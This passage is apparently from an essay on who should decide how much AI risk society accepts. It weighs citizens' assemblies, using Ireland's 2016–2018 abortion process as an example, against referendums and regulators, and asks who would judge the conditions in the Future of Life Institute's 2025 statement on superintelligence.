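A citizens' assembly, unlike these bodies, asks ordinary people what they think. It chooses them at random, gives them time to question experts and each other, and asks for a recommendation. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair discussed the constitutional ban on abortion over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017. They recommended changing it, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018.

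A small random group can represent a large population well. If 60 percent of people worldwide would reject a certain AI risk after hearing the evidence, the chance that most members of a random assembly of 100 would accept it is only about 2 percent. A vote among five developers has no statistical link to public opinion. The calculation assumes that the organisers choose the witnesses fairly and that the people invited attend, which is hard to ensure worldwide. An AI company that funded the assembly, picked the experts and wrote the question could get almost any answer it wanted.

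Assemblies are best suited to questions about values, such as how many years people would wait for a safer system. If a separate group of experts judged the evidence, either group could change its mind without forcing the other to start again.

A referendum gives everyone in a country a vote and can bind its government, which most citizens' assemblies can't. But voters have less reason to study the question than assembly members, who know that their opinion counts for one in a hundred. Campaigns would be expensive, and AI companies have the most money to spend. A yes-or-no ballot also wouldn't let voters choose between building now and building later. Even an American referendum would exclude most of the people at risk, because they live in other countries.

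Assemblies are also slow. The Irish process took about eighteen months from the first discussion of abortion to the referendum, and few people would want to repeat it for every new AI model. An assembly could instead set a limit in advance, such as the total risk that developers may impose over five years, and leave regulators to apply it to each case. Regulators could make most decisions quickly enough, but an emergency would still fall to whichever government could act that day.

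In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This rightly separates what experts can judge from what everyone else has to accept. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide that either condition had been met. A president who wanted to win a race might declare both met after a favourable poll and the approval of a few friendly scientists. If every country had to be satisfied, one government could keep the prohibition in place forever. States that agreed to the prohibition could avoid both problems by settling beforehand which scientific body would report, how they would consult the public in each country, and how many of them would have to agree before anyone could build superintelligence.
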